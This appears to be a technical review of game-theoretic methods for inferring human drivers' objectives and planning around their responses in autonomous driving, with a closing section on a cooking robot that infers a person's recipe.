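An exact record of every state and action makes the problem much easier. If each cost is a weighted sum of known features, the remaining unknowns enter the KKT conditions linearly. The observer can then solve for each driver's weights separately, because the record already shows what the others did. Several earlier methods do this by choosing the weights that minimise the residual, the amount by which the recorded behaviour violates the conditions. *Online Bayesian Learning of Agent Behavior in Differential Games* (2026) develops a Bayesian method for interacting agents and notes that earlier residual methods either needed extensive information about the agents' objectives or covered only one agent.

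Residual methods treat the recorded trajectories as exact, which makes them sensitive to noise. In the two-driver example, d_R = 4v_R − 3v_F, so measuring the rear driver's speed 1 metre per second too high raises the inferred preference by 4. Peters and colleagues instead use constrained maximum likelihood, which searches for an equilibrium trajectory near the measurements and so can filter out jitter that no driver would have produced. From noisy, partial observations of the cars' states, it estimates everyone's objectives and the complete trajectories. It can also forecast the cars' motion during an encounter by extending the estimated equilibrium past the last observation. In simulated traffic, it consistently recovered objectives more accurately than existing methods.

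A car in traffic has to update its estimates quickly. *LUCIDGames* (Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester, 2020) uses an unscented Kalman filter to estimate each nearby driver's preferred speed, preferred lane and aggressiveness. The filter represents the possible values as a bell curve. At each step, it takes a small set of guesses spread across the curve (13 when there are two other drivers), solves the game for each guess, and compares the predicted positions with the observed ones. It then moves the curve towards the guesses whose predictions were closest. On a 16-core processor, one round of estimation and planning took an average of 8 milliseconds with two cars, 26 with three and 87 with four.

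In 50 simulations of 12 seconds each, the median error in preferred speed fell by a factor of 100 and the error in preferred lane by a factor of 20, while the error in aggressiveness only halved. Aggressiveness doesn't show when cars are far apart, but Le Cleac'h and colleagues point out that it doesn't affect the forecast then either. After about a second, forecasts of the next three seconds were nearly as accurate as those made with the true objectives. They were much better than forecasts that assumed everyone would continue straight ahead at a constant speed in ramp merging, but only slightly better in highway overtaking.

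A bell curve has a single peak, so it poorly represents uncertainty about whether a driver will turn left or go straight. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (Jain, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network that can return a distribution with several peaks. During training, the network generates possible objectives for a recorded encounter, a game solver turns them into trajectories, and the training procedure adjusts the network so that the trajectories match the recording. The recordings don't need to be labeled with anyone's objectives. The network also learns which objectives are common, which provides a starting belief about a new driver. Training on 560 simulated encounters took about 14 hours, but the trained network doesn't need the game solver and can draw 1,000 possible objectives in about 7 milliseconds.

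The main test was a simulated intersection where an oncoming driver either turned left or went straight. Before the driver entered the intersection, many goals explained the approach almost equally well, so maximum likelihood could pick one more or less arbitrarily. A run counted as a collision if the cars came closer than they ever did when the robot knew the driver's goal. In runs where the driver turned left and arrived first, a robot using maximum likelihood collided 17.1 percent of the time, barely less than the 17.8 percent for a robot that ignored the driver's behaviour and drew a goal at random from the starting belief. A robot that used the most probable goal from the Bayesian method collided in 0.8 percent of these runs, and one that planned for the whole distribution over goals never collided. The simulator drew drivers' goals from the same distribution in training and testing,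 which favours a method that learns how common each goal is.

Jain and colleagues then added camera images. In one simulation, blue cars always turned left and red cars always went straight, so color stood in for turn signals. The images cut the collision rate from 1.6 percent to zero when the other driver turned left and arrived first, a difference of only a few collisions. They also helped the robot avoid unnecessary steering when the other driver went straight.

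Some objectives can't be inferred from behaviour, however good the method is. In another simulation, one car followed another on a single-lane road. When the rear driver wanted to go slower than the front driver, the network identified the rear driver's preferred speed precisely. But when the front car was holding the rear driver back, the network correctly returned a broad distribution close to its starting belief, because the rear driver's behaviour revealed little about how much faster they wanted to go.

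The methods described so far assume that each agent picks a single best trajectory. In *Inverse Mixed Strategy Games with Generative Trajectory Models*, Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2025) instead assume that each agent follows a mixed strategy, a probability distribution over trajectories. One neural network learns how agents usually move, given their recent path and their goal. Another learns the cost of interference between two agents' paths. At equilibrium, each agent's distribution minimises the expected cost of interference plus a penalty for departing from its usual movement. The method returns a learned cost and a forecast, but no readable quantities such as a preferred speed.

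In the tests, a robot and four simulated agents started on a circle 4 metres in radius, and each had to reach the opposite side. The robot didn't know the other agents' costs or how they planned. It collided in 1 percent of tests, or 2 percent with noisy measurements. The rate was 8 percent when the robot used only the network for usual movement, and 17 percent when it ignored the other agents. Training took 18 minutes on 50 recorded trials, and each planning step took 0.08 seconds. However, the network for usual movement was trained on agents that were already avoiding each other, so the method doesn't cleanly separate what agents want from how they react.

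### When the drivers misjudge each other

Inverse games usually assume that the drivers know one another's objectives and that only the observer doesn't. Le Cleac'h and colleagues make this assumption so that the robot won't have to "estimate the estimates" of other agents. They report that their method still works when simulated drivers know each other's objectives only roughly.

*Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) gives an example of drivers who badly misjudge each other. Two cars are travelling almost side by side on a two-lane road. Both drivers want the top lane, which driver 1 already occupies, but each is wrong about which lane the other wants. Driver 1, for instance, thinks driver 2 wants the bottom lane. So both drive too cautiously and deadlock. An ordinary ("level-1") observer may conclude that both drivers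 want to stay in their lanes, and will then fail to predict that driver 2 will move over.

A level-2 inverse game gives each driver a private version of the game. Driver i's version, Θ_i, contains that driver's own objective and their estimates of everyone else's. The driver works out an equilibrium of this private game and carries out their own part of it. The cars' actual movements combine these parts, so they need not form an equilibrium of the real game. The observer's problem becomes

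choose Θ_1, …, Θ_N to maximise p(y | x, u)

where driver i's part of (x, u) comes from an equilibrium of the game Θ_i

For the two cars, the observer has to estimate each driver's target position across the road and the target each driver attributes to the other, which makes four numbers instead of two. The algorithm starts with a guess, solves both private games, and calculates how a small change in each number would alter the predicted movements. It then adjusts the numbers so the predictions better match the observed movements, and repeats.

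In the simulated lane change, the centre of the top lane was 1 metre from the middle of the road. The observer received positions with a typical error of 0.1 metres and looked at 1.5 seconds of driving at a time. During the deadlock, the level-1 and level-2 methods both wrongly inferred that the drivers were aiming for somewhere near the middle of the road. The level-2 method also wrongly inferred that each driver thought the other was aiming for the middle. Once driver 2 began to change lanes, the level-2 method quickly inferred what driver 2 believed about driver 1. It also detected that driver 1 expected driver 2 to prefer the bottom lane, but it never recovered the exact value because this belief stopped affecting how driver 1 drove after the cars separated.

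Both methods eventually found that the drivers wanted the top lane. Only the level-2 method could explain the deadlock as a misunderstanding, but it didn't reach the right explanation until the deadlock was ending, which would have been too late to help a robot resolve it.

Khan and colleagues also simulated 64 lane changes with different mistaken beliefs. Moderate mistakes could still lead to a successful, if sometimes aggressive, lane change, but larger mistakes often caused a deadlock. In simpler games with linear motion and quadratic costs, the level-1 method fitted the data much worse than the level-2 method when the agents' views of each other differed greatly.

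The best level-2 explanation always fits at least as well as the best level-1 explanation, because level 1 is the special case in which everyone has the same, correct view. A better fit is therefore not enough to show that drivers have misjudged each other. The search is also non-convex, even in these simpler games. In one example, two sets of estimates have errors of 0.06 and 0.60, and the set halfway between them has an error of 0.40. In a convex problem, the error at the halfway point could be at most 0.33, the average of the two.

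### Several equilibria, or none

The merge has two plausible equilibria, depending on who goes first, and this can mislead an observer about what people want. Suppose the driver yields. If the observer tries the driver's true objectives, but its game solver returns the equilibrium in which the driver goes first, those objectives will seem to explain the yielding poorly. The observer may then settle on objectives that make yielding the only equilibrium, such as an exaggerated dislike of being near other cars. Methods that run a solver on each guess, as *LUCIDGames* does, are prone to this error. Constrained maximum likelihood is less prone to it because it searches over trajectories as well as objectives, so it can choose the equilibrium that best matches the data, unless the search gets stuck near another one.

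Even if the car knows everyone's objectives, it has to predict which equilibrium will occur. Sun and colleagues point to research that takes the objectives as given and infers the equilibrium from behaviour. Suppose a yielding driver would have slowed by 1 metre per second by now, and a driver who is going first wouldn't have slowed at all. The car measures a slowdown of 0.6, with a typical error of 0.5. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives a probability of only 0.60 that the driver is yielding. Once a yielding driver would have slowed by 3 metres per second, the car could distinguish the two cases almost perfectly with the same sensor, but it would have less road left.

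People may not play equilibria at all. Dragan's objection that they don't solve full games in everyday life applies here too. If the rear driver in the first example prefers to drive at 14 and isn't paying attention to the car in front, the inverse game will still infer a preferred speed of 20 and wrongly predict that the driver will speed up when the lane clears. Assuming an equilibrium can therefore cause the opposite of the error it was meant to fix.

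The simulations can't settle whether people play equilibria, because the simulated drivers chose their actions by solving games. Evidence from human driving is mixed. Jain and colleagues cite two 2023 studies in which building game solvers into neural networks improved forecasts of recorded human behaviour. Le Cleac'h and colleagues cite a comparison on highway recordings in which assuming constant speed gave better forecasts than several more elaborate driver models. Those models did not solve games, so the comparison is weak evidence about equilibria, but it suggests that ordinary highway driving is often too uneventful to test for them.

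Some methods relax the assumption of perfect rationality. In *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026) penalise agents for departing from a reference behaviour, with a larger penalty near obstacles and other agents. Their agents also follow feedback strategies, which respond to the current state instead of fixing a whole plan in advance. A neural network infers the weights in each agent's objective from recent trajectories and, where available, a map.

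Liu and colleagues compared this method with that of Peters and colleagues in 50 simulated trials of each task. Neither method had any collisions when two agents swapped places. With 20 agents, the new method had 4 collisions and the older one had 15. In a five-car ramp merge, the new method had none and the older one had 3. But the methods differ in both how they infer objectives and how they plan, so the comparison doesn't show that allowing for imperfect rationality reduced collisions. The paper's accuracy figures for the inferred objectives are also unreliable, because several exceed the maximum possible under its own formula.

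## Planning with a model of how the other agent will respond

Once the merging car has an estimate of what the driver in the next lane wants, it can work out how that driver would respond to each of its own moves. The smallest version of the problem gives each of them two choices:

| | Driver yields | Driver holds speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Car merges** | 3, 1 | −10, −10 |
| **Car waits** | 0, 0 | 0, 2 |

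The first number in each cell is the car's payoff and the second is the driver's. The driver would prefer that nobody cut in, but minds a collision far more.

"Merge and yield" is a Nash equilibrium because the car's payoff would drop from 3 to 0 if it waited, and the driver's would drop from 1 to −10 by holding. "Wait and hold" is another because the car's payoff would drop from 0 to −10 if it merged, and the driver's would drop from 2 to 0 by yielding. In a third equilibrium, both choose at random, with the car merging with probability 2/13 and the driver holding with probability 3/13, so they crash about 3.6 percent of the time.

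Suppose the car first predicts that the driver will hold, then plans its own action. Given that prediction, waiting is worth 0 and merging is worth −10, so the car waits. The prediction turns out to be correct, because a driver next to a waiting car does best by holding.

A car that plans as a Stackelberg leader predicts the driver's best response to each action it could take, then picks the action with the best outcome for itself. Here it merges, because the driver's best response is then to yield, which gives the car a payoff of 3. If it waited, the driver's best response would be to hold, and the car would get 0.

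The leader's plan is only as good as its prediction that the driver will yield. If the driver holds anyway with probability q, merging is worth

3(1 − q) − 10q = 3 − 13q

which is positive only when q is below 3/13, or about 0.23. The Boltzmann rule makes this look like a safe bet. Yielding is worth 11 more than holding once the car has merged, so with β = 1 the driver holds only about once in 60,000 merges. But the rule describes drivers who have seen the car. If a quarter of drivers are looking at their phones and carry on regardless, q is at least 0.25 and the car should wait.

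### Planning through the driver's best response

Real cars choose steering and acceleration from a continuous range, so a planner can't list the outcomes in a table. The planner that Sadigh, Sastry, Seshia and Dragan published in 2016 applies the Stackelberg leader's reasoning to whole trajectories. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) describes it in full. The planner uses the same learned reward, R_H, for every driver. Let a_R and a_H now stand for sequences of actions over a short horizon. The car picks the a_R that maximises R_R(a_R, BR(a_R)), where BR(a_R) is the a_H that maximises R_H(a_R, a_H). The driver would have to know the car's plan to respond this way, but Sadigh argues that the horizon is short enough for a driver to extrapolate what the car is doing.

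To improve a candidate plan, the planner needs to know how the car's reward changes when the plan changes slightly:

dR_R/da_R = ∂R_R/∂a_R + (∂R_R/∂a_H)(∂BR/∂a_R)

The first term is the direct effect of the change. The second is the effect that comes through the driver, and it contains the difficult part, ∂BR/∂a_R, because the best response is itself the result of an optimisation. Sadigh gets it by implicit differentiation. At the best response, the slope of R_H with respect to the driver's own actions is zero. It must still be zero after the car's plan changes and the driver adjusts, so

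(∂²R_H/∂a_H²)(∂BR/∂a_R) + ∂²R_H/∂a_H∂a_R = 0

∂BR/∂a_R = −(∂²R_H/∂a_H²)⁻¹ (∂²R_H/∂a_H∂a_R)

The planner solves the driver's problem once for each candidate plan, then uses the solution to calculate how the driver's response would shift if the plan changed slightly. It doesn't have to solve the problem again for each change.

Take a car that has already pulled in ahead of a driver, with each of them choosing a speed in metres per second. The driver would like to do 16 but also wants to match the car in front:

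R_H = −(v_H − 16)² − 3(v_H − v_R)²

The best response is v_H = 4 + 0.75v_R, so the driver slows by 0.75 m/s for every 1 m/s that the car slows. The formula gives the same slope, since the second derivative is −8 and the cross derivative is 6.

Now suppose the car wants to do 15 itself and wants the driver to do 9:

R_R = −(v_R − 15)² − (v_H − 9)²

A planner that treats the driver's speed as fixed gains nothing by slowing down, so it picks 15, and the driver settles at 15.25. When the planner includes the second term, it picks 12 and the driver slows to 13.

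Sadigh's planner follows this gradient with a quasi-Newton method, which uses an estimate of the reward's curvature to take larger steps. It finds a local optimum, so a very different plan might be better. The car carries out only the first action, observes what the driver did, and plans again. Replanning corrects a wrong prediction quickly, unless the car has already committed to entering a gap that the driver isn't opening.

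### Making a driver slow down, change lanes or go first

Sadigh tested the planner by giving the car an ordinary driving reward, for avoiding collisions and keeping up speed, and adding a term for influencing a human driver. When the added term penalised the driver's speed, the car merged in front so that the driver would brake. When the term rewarded the car for getting the driver to move further left or right, the car blocked two lanes and left the third open. At a four-way intersection, where the car had to get the driver to cross first, it backed up slightly. This behaviour came from the optimisation, without anyone programming reversing as a signal, because crossing is safer when the car is further back.

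Ten licensed drivers then took the human's place, using a steering wheel and pedals in a simulator that showed the road from above. The study compared how they drove when the car had the added term and when it didn't:

| Intended effect | Result | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the driver down | Squared speed was lower | F(1, 160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001 |
| Move the driver left or right | Drivers moved to the intended side | F(2, 227) = 55.58, p < 0.0001 |
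| Get the driver to cross first | More drivers crossed first | χ²(1, 129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001 |

The drivers moved in the intended direction but did not match the simulated driver who followed the model exactly. So the planner could influence real people even though its model of them was imperfect, at least in a simple simulator with one other driver on the road.

The study changed the car's reward, so it doesn't show that this planner beats one that treats drivers as moving obstacles. However, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) reports that this planner is more efficient.

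### Planning several seconds ahead

Overtaking takes several seconds, and no driver can know another car's plan that far in advance. A long plan also takes a lot of computation. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, notes that even the basic nested problem is hard to solve in real time.

*Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) divides the work between two planners. The strategic planner looks five seconds ahead in half-second steps, using a crude model that tracks only the cars' relative position and speed and each car's lateral position on the road. Working backwards from the last step, it calculates how likely each human response is under the Boltzmann rule for every state and every action of the autonomous car, and then which action is best for the autonomous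 car. In this game, the human driver responds to what the autonomous car is doing at that step and doesn't need to know the rest of its plan.

The output is a table, computed in advance, of the long-run values of about 227,000 states. The tactical planner uses a realistic model of the car to plan only half a second ahead. When it scores a plan, it adds the table's value for the state in which the plan ends, so it can choose a move whose benefit comes only later.

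Fisac and colleagues tested this on a simulated two-lane highway with a simulated human driver. In one scenario, the car started behind the human in the same lane. With only the tactical planner, it sped up, then braked and stayed behind. With the table as well, it closed in on the human, because the strategic game predicted that this would make the human change lanes. If the human did not, the car changed lanes itself and overtook.

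The planner's strategy amounted to tailgating. The reward used in the test included safety, but it also favoured being ahead of the human. Fisac and colleagues point out that how aggressively the car drives depends on the reward its designers choose, and that the designers could penalise it for making others manoeuvre abruptly.

The strategic game includes only two vehicles because the computation grows exponentially with the number of vehicles. *Hierarchical Game-Based Multi-Agent Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) handles heavier traffic by selecting a few road users as players, based on a graph of who is interacting with whom.

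### Counting on the driver to give way

Critics of the 2016 planner object that a driver who always accommodates the car allows it to be pushy. Fisac and colleagues tested this by switching the influence term, (∂R_R/∂a_H)(∂BR/∂a_R), on and off. In a merge where the car started behind the human, the car overtook and then moved across when the term was off. When the term was on, the car tried to move across before it had passed the human, and they collided. In some other situations the term made no difference.

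In a second test, the car approached a human who kept to a slow, constant speed. This planner had no strategic table, but it looked two seconds ahead and assumed that the human knew its plan. It kept predicting that the human would accelerate out of the way, and the car had to brake abruptly. Looking further ahead didn't help, because the assumption about what the human knew was still wrong.

These are a few simulated cases, but the mechanism is clear from the merge game, where a pure leader acts as if q were zero. Fisac and colleagues left the influence term out of their tactical planner. The planner improves the car's plan while holding the predicted human response fixed, then updates that response and repeats both steps.

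They also reduced β in the strategic game, which lowers the planner's confidence in its human model. The car overtook at β = 1 and stayed behind when β was below 0.3. The merge game has a similar threshold at β = 0.11, where q reaches 3/13. A low β protects against drivers who don't respond, but it also makes the car hesitate around drivers who would respond. Sarkar and Czarnecki, in *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games Under Bounded Rationality*, also consider full rationality too strong an assumption for human driving, and replace it with models adapted from behavioural game theory.

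Another response is to reverse the roles and treat the human as the leader. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (2022), a review, supports this choice on the grounds that people may react more slowly than the car and have less information. The car can replan many times before a person changes course. In the merge game, though, the choice of leader settles who goes first before any planning takes place. If the driver leads, the driver does not yield and the car waits, so the car again treats the driver as an obstacle.

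### When both expect to lead

Two drivers approaching a merge have no agreed way of deciding who leads. Geary, Ramamoorthy and Gouk (2020) simulated what happens when they disagree in *Resolving Conflict in Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*. One car had to change lanes, but a second car was beside it in the target lane. Each car planned for the outcome it expected. The study recorded how long both took to reach their goals, counting any failure as 10 seconds.

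| Who leads | Average time |
|---|---|
| Both cars expect the merging car to lead | 6.25 s |
| Both cars expect the other car to lead | 4.87 s |
| Each car expects to lead | 9.89 s |
| Each car expects to follow | 10.0 s |

When each car expected to lead, the two almost always failed to finish safely. When each expected to follow, they kept trying to make room for each other and never finished. The merge game has the same two failures, and gives each player −10 when both lead and 0 when both follow. Even when the cars agreed on who would lead, they could still collide if the merging car was meant to go ahead but had started behind.

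*Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merge Scenarios* (2021) uses the two roles to describe whether a driver intends to proceed or yield. The car must then also infer the driver's role. With the payoffs above, it should merge only once it is more than 77 percent sure that the driver is a follower.

Leading also requires commitment, which replanning weakens. Being able to back out of a merge makes the car safer, but it also gives the driver more reason not to yield. Suppose the car can still pull back after it starts to merge, for a payoff of −1. If the driver holds, pulling back is better than a collision (−10), so a car that replans will pull back. A driver who knows this gets 2 by holding and only 1 by yielding, and therefore holds. Starting to merge is then worth −1, so the car does better to wait.

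Game theorists call a plan time-inconsistent if the leader would no longer choose it once the game is under way. *When the Correct Model Fails* (2025) links this property to the finding that a leader with a perfectly accurate model of the follower's responses may still not reach its best strategy. This happened frequently in the paper's simulations, where the leader learned the follower's responses as it went along.

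### Drivers who care about each other's payoffs

Geary and colleagues point out that nobody needs to agree on a leader if both assignments lead to the same outcome. That can happen when drivers care about each other. Psychologists measure how people divide rewards between themselves and someone else, and call the result social value orientation. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, express it as an angle φ:

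utility = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × other's reward

An egoistic driver has φ = 0° and ignores the other driver's reward. A prosocial driver, at 45°, weighs both rewards equally, and an altruistic driver, at 90°, counts only the other's reward. A competitive driver, at −45°, wants to get more reward than the other driver.

In the merge game, letting the car in gives the driver cos φ + 3 sin φ, and making it wait gives 2 cos φ. The driver prefers to let the car in when φ is above about 18° (tan φ > 1/3). Such a driver yields even as the leader, so the car can merge whichever of them leads. With these rewards, the formula goes wrong at −45°. It implies that the driver would rather crash than yield, because yielding leaves the driver's reward 2 below the car's, while a crash gives both the same reward.

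The car estimates φ during an encounter by predicting the driver's trajectory for a range of angles and giving more weight to the angles whose predictions match what the driver does. In one simulated merge, the estimate was uncertain until the cars began to affect each other, then quickly settled close to the true value and drifted away from it afterwards.

Schwarting and colleagues tested their predictions on 92 merges in recordings from a US highway. The baseline predictor had each driver treat the others as obstacles that stay in their lanes. Compared with this baseline, modelling the merge as a game between egoistic drivers cut the mean squared error in predicted position by 5 percent. The reduction was 18 percent with the best constant angle for each driver and 25 percent when the angle was updated throughout.

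Most of the improvement therefore came from φ. But any adjustable number tuned to a driver's recent motion would probably help, so this doesn't prove that drivers weigh each other's rewards. In the merge the paper illustrates, the driver in the target lane appeared egoistic at two seconds, prosocial at five while dropping back, and egoistic again once the other car had merged. φ changes so fast here that it seems to describe the current manoeuvre more than the driver's character. Merging drivers also appeared significantly more competitive than the others, but any driver whose lane is ending has to be somewhat assertive.

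Geary and colleagues use a similar weighting, with a share α of the other's reward and 1 − α of one's own, and add a refinement. If the other driver is altruistic too, what they want already includes some concern for you:

r₁* = (1 − α₁)r₁ + α₁r₂*

r₂* = (1 − α₂)r₂ + α₂r₁*

Here r is a driver's own payoff and r* is the reward that guides their choice. If both shares are one half, solving the two equations gives r₁* = ⅔r₁ + ⅓r₂, so each driver gives their own payoff twice the weight of the other's. Geary and colleagues report that this model explained people's decisions in their experiments better than existing game-theoretic models of driving.

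Schwarting and colleagues also don't assume a leader, because in much traffic it isn't clear who should lead. Their planner looks for a Nash equilibrium in which everyone chooses at the same time. It replaces each driver's optimisation with its KKT conditions, as the inverse-game methods do, and solves them all together. In a simulated left turn across oncoming traffic, the car waited for two egoistic drivers to pass and turned in front of an altruistic one who slowed down.

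This removes the leader's advantage, but there can still be more than one equilibrium. If the car's solver returns the one where the car merges and the driver yields, but the driver expects the car to wait and keeps going, they collide, just as they would if both planned as leaders.

### Learning responses from recorded traffic

A car can also predict responses without assuming that the driver optimises anything. A neural network takes the recent motion of everyone nearby together with one candidate plan for the car, and returns the probabilities of what the driver will do:

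P(driver's motion | recent motion, car's plan)

This is plan-conditioned prediction, and the planners of Mustafa and colleagues and of Distelzweig and colleagues both rely on it.

To train the network, researchers usually take recordings of human traffic and treat what one car did next as if it had been that car's plan. The network then learns how drivers behave when someone merges in front of them, but planning requires predicting how this particular driver would behave if the planner's car merged. The two can differ a lot, because people choose when to merge.

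Suppose half of drivers are accommodating and hold speed 5 percent of the time when someone merges, while the other half are pushy and hold 60 percent of the time. People can often tell them apart, perhaps because an accommodating driver eases off a little beforehand. They merge in front of 80 percent of the accommodating drivers they meet and 10 percent of the pushy ones. If the network's inputs don't capture the cue, it learns the average over the merges that took place:

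(0.8 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.6) / (0.8 + 0.1) = 0.11

That is well below 0.23, so the car merges, with an expected payoff of about 1.6. But the car can't detect the cue and merges in front of all drivers alike, so they hold 32.5 percent of the time and the average payoff is −1.2. The network fits the recordings perfectly, and the mistake is treating the correlation between merging and yielding as the effect of merging on yielding.

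Recordings can also have the opposite bias, making drivers look less accommodating than they are, if people force their way in mainly when traffic is packed and nobody wants to yield.

A network's predictions can also reverse cause and effect. A driver may slow down for an unrelated reason, and a second driver may then merge into the gap. If the network receives the second driver's whole future path, it can attribute the slowdown to the merge, even though the slowdown came first. Predicting in short steps, with each step depending only on what has already happened, prevents this error, but not errors caused by cues missing from the network's input.

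If the car had more informative inputs and could detect a driver easing off, it would merge in front of accommodating drivers for an average payoff of 2.35 and wait for pushy ones. The most direct remedy is an experiment in which the car varies its timing at random, within safe limits, and records how drivers respond, so that its choices can't depend on anything the driver was already doing.

A commercial robotaxi can drive assertively without planning around people's responses. Even a car that treats other drivers as moving obstacles will merge more boldly if its engineers let it accept smaller gaps, so Waymo's description of its cars as "confidently assertive" doesn't show whether they plan around those responses.

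## Acting to find out what a person wants and whether they will adapt

The merging car can learn little about the driver in the next lane while it stays in its own, because courteous and hurried drivers may both hold their speed when nobody is in their way. If the car edges over, the two types are likely to respond differently. When a robot chooses an action partly to learn from the person's response, researchers call it active information gathering.

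### Measuring what a response would reveal

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. If b(θ) is the probability that the robot gives to each possible value θ of whatever is hidden, the entropy of its belief is

H(b) = −Σ b(θ) log b(θ)

Entropy is zero when the robot is certain and highest when every value is equally likely. With logarithms to base 2, two equally likely types give an entropy of 1 bit. The expected information gain of an action a_R is the amount by which the robot expects the person's response to lower that figure:

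gain(a_R) = H(b) − E[H(b′)]

Here b′ is the belief after a Bayes update on the response, and E averages over the responses that the robot thinks possible.

Suppose the courteous and hurried drivers from earlier yield to a nudge with probabilities 0.731 and 0.119, respectively. The car initially considers both types equally likely, so its entropy is 1 bit. The overall probability of the driver yielding is 0.43, which would leave 0.58 bits of entropy, and the probability of the driver not yielding is 0.57, which would leave 0.78 bits. The average is 0.70 bits, so the nudge has an expected information gain of 0.30 bits. Staying in lane gains no information if both types would carry on as before.

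A car that maximised information alone would go on provoking the driver and neglect its own journey. Planners therefore add the ordinary task reward, with a weight λ:

score(a_R) = gain(a_R) + λ · R_R

Solving the POMDP exactly would make λ unnecessary, because information would then count only as far as it improved later decisions. Without an exact solution, designers set λ by trial and error.

### Testing whether a driver is paying attention

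*Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) applied this score to driving, where the hidden quantity was whether a human driver was attentive or distracted. For each candidate plan, the car predicts each type of driver's best response, works out how that response would change its belief, and averages the remaining entropy over the two types. It then improves the plan by following the gradient, using the same derivative of the driver's best response as the researchers' earlier planner.

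Each type of driver needs its own reward function. The researchers learned one from driving-simulator data, then lowered its weight on avoiding collisions to model distracted drivers. This is a crude approximation, because distracted drivers want to avoid crashing as much as anyone but fail to look.

The planner produced a different probe in each of three simulated situations. The car nudged into the lane of a driver beside it on a highway, braked slightly when a driver was behind it, and inched forward at an intersection. A car that only watched and avoided collisions sometimes mistook a distracted driver for an attentive one, or the reverse.

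Eight licensed drivers aged 21 to 26 then drove in the simulator, sometimes watching the road and sometimes playing a game on a phone. Across both cars, the estimated probability that a driver was attentive averaged 0.66 when drivers watched the road and 0.34 when they played the game. The probing car distinguished attentive from distracted driving significantly better than the passive car did (F = 1444.8). An F statistic this large from eight people probably reflects many readings of the car's belief during each drive, and it is weak evidence of how other drivers would react.

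As the car learned that a driver was distracted, it moved back to its own lane, braked less, or backed away from the intersection. The later journal version, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, reports that probing gave the car more information and also made it more efficient.

### States where goals pull apart

A kitchen robot has to distinguish more possibilities than whether a person is attentive or distracted. Ghose and colleagues' robot tracks up to 30 possible meals. They look for "critical decision points", states in which the person's next action will distinguish between many goals at once. For example, if a cook has gathered ingredients that would suit a salad or a stew, whether they put the kale in the bowl or the pan shows which one they are making.

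To find such states, the robot uses the same averages over ways of pursuing a goal as in its belief update. For goal i, the average π̄_i gives the probabilities of the person's next action. The disagreement score of a state s, given the history of actions h, adds up the differences between every pair of goals:

M(s, h) = Σ_{i<j} D(π̄_i, π̄_j)

D is any symmetric measure of how far apart two distributions are. A state is a critical decision point if M exceeds a chosen threshold.

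The robot can make a person's next action more informative by first doing the tasks that the person would do whatever their goal. Suppose parfait and oatmeal both need a spoon, but only parfait needs sugar and only oatmeal needs salt. While the spoon is on the shelf, a cook making either dish fetches it with probability 0.6, and otherwise fetches the sugar for parfait or the salt for oatmeal. The total variation distance between the action probabilities for the two dishes, which is half the sum of their absolute differences, is then 0.4. If the robot fetches the spoon first, the cook fetches only the sugar or the salt, depending on the dish, and the distance rises to 1.

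M counts every pair of goals equally, including goals that the robot has almost ruled out. Information gain weights goals by the robot's current belief, so it ignores those goals. But the belief is often wrong early in a recipe, and the weighting can then mislead the robot.

To choose an action, the robot builds a look-ahead tree from the current state. The tree branches over the robot's possible actions, then over the person's likely replies given the goal the robot currently considers most likely for them, and so on to a fixed depth. The robot scores the states at the ends of the branches, takes the first action on the path to the highest-scoring one, and replans after the person replies.

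The score needs careful reading. The general formula in the paper is

J = λ₁ · C + λ₂ · M

where C is a task cost, and the robot picks the future with the lowest J. Taken literally, with positive weights, this would steer the robot away from critical decision points, because M is high there. The paper's text says plainly that a high M is desirable. The formula therefore works only if its second term is a cost that falls as a future becomes more informative, such as −M.

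Both applications replace M with a quantity of that kind. In the cooking task, it is the cosine similarity between the robot's current belief and the belief it would hold after the imagined actions. This similarity is low when the actions would change the belief. In hide-and-seek, it is the distance from the person's predicted position to the nearest critical decision point. The cooking task's C has the same sign problem. Ghose and colleagues compute it as a "generality" score, which is high when many policies would include the imagined actions. They want the robot to prefer general actions, so the cost has to fall as generality rises.

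### Thirty recipes and a game of hide-and-seek

In the cooking simulation, a robot and a simulated person took turns, one action each, to make one of 30 kinds of pasta, stew, salad, oatmeal, smoothie or parfait. A neural network trained on 300,000 action sequences estimated which meal they were making, and was correct for 84 percent of the sequences held back for testing. The robot looked four moves ahead and considered only the five most likely actions at each move.

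It first guessed the right meal within the first third of the task, on average, and made its last wrong guess around the middle. Both came earlier than with any of the three comparison methods. One of these was the information-gain approach of Sadigh and colleagues, adapted for cooking. Another, Bayesian Delegation, updates a belief about the goal and helps with the likeliest one. The last used critical decision points but ignored the history of actions. The number of extra steps shows what the earlier guesses were worth:

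| Method | Simulation, average | Real robot, smoothie | Real robot, parfait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical decision points with history | 0.70 | 1 | 3 |
| Information gain | 7.02 | 7 | 8 |
| Critical decision points without history | 9.46 | 7 | 8 |
| Bayesian Delegation | 11.0 | 10 | 10 |

A recipe took 18.7 steps on average with no mistakes. With eleven extra steps, the person did about 15 of the 19 useful steps, so the robot barely helped. The information-gain robot tended to commit too early, for instance by fetching an onion when the person was making a smoothie.

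The set-up partly explains the margin over Bayesian Delegation. Ghose and colleagues had to adapt that method from simultaneous action to turn-taking, and their version looked only two moves ahead. The simulated person also followed the same recipe models that had generated the network's training data, so the simulations never tested the robot with a cook whose habits were new to it. In the two real-robot trials, one of the researchers played the cook.

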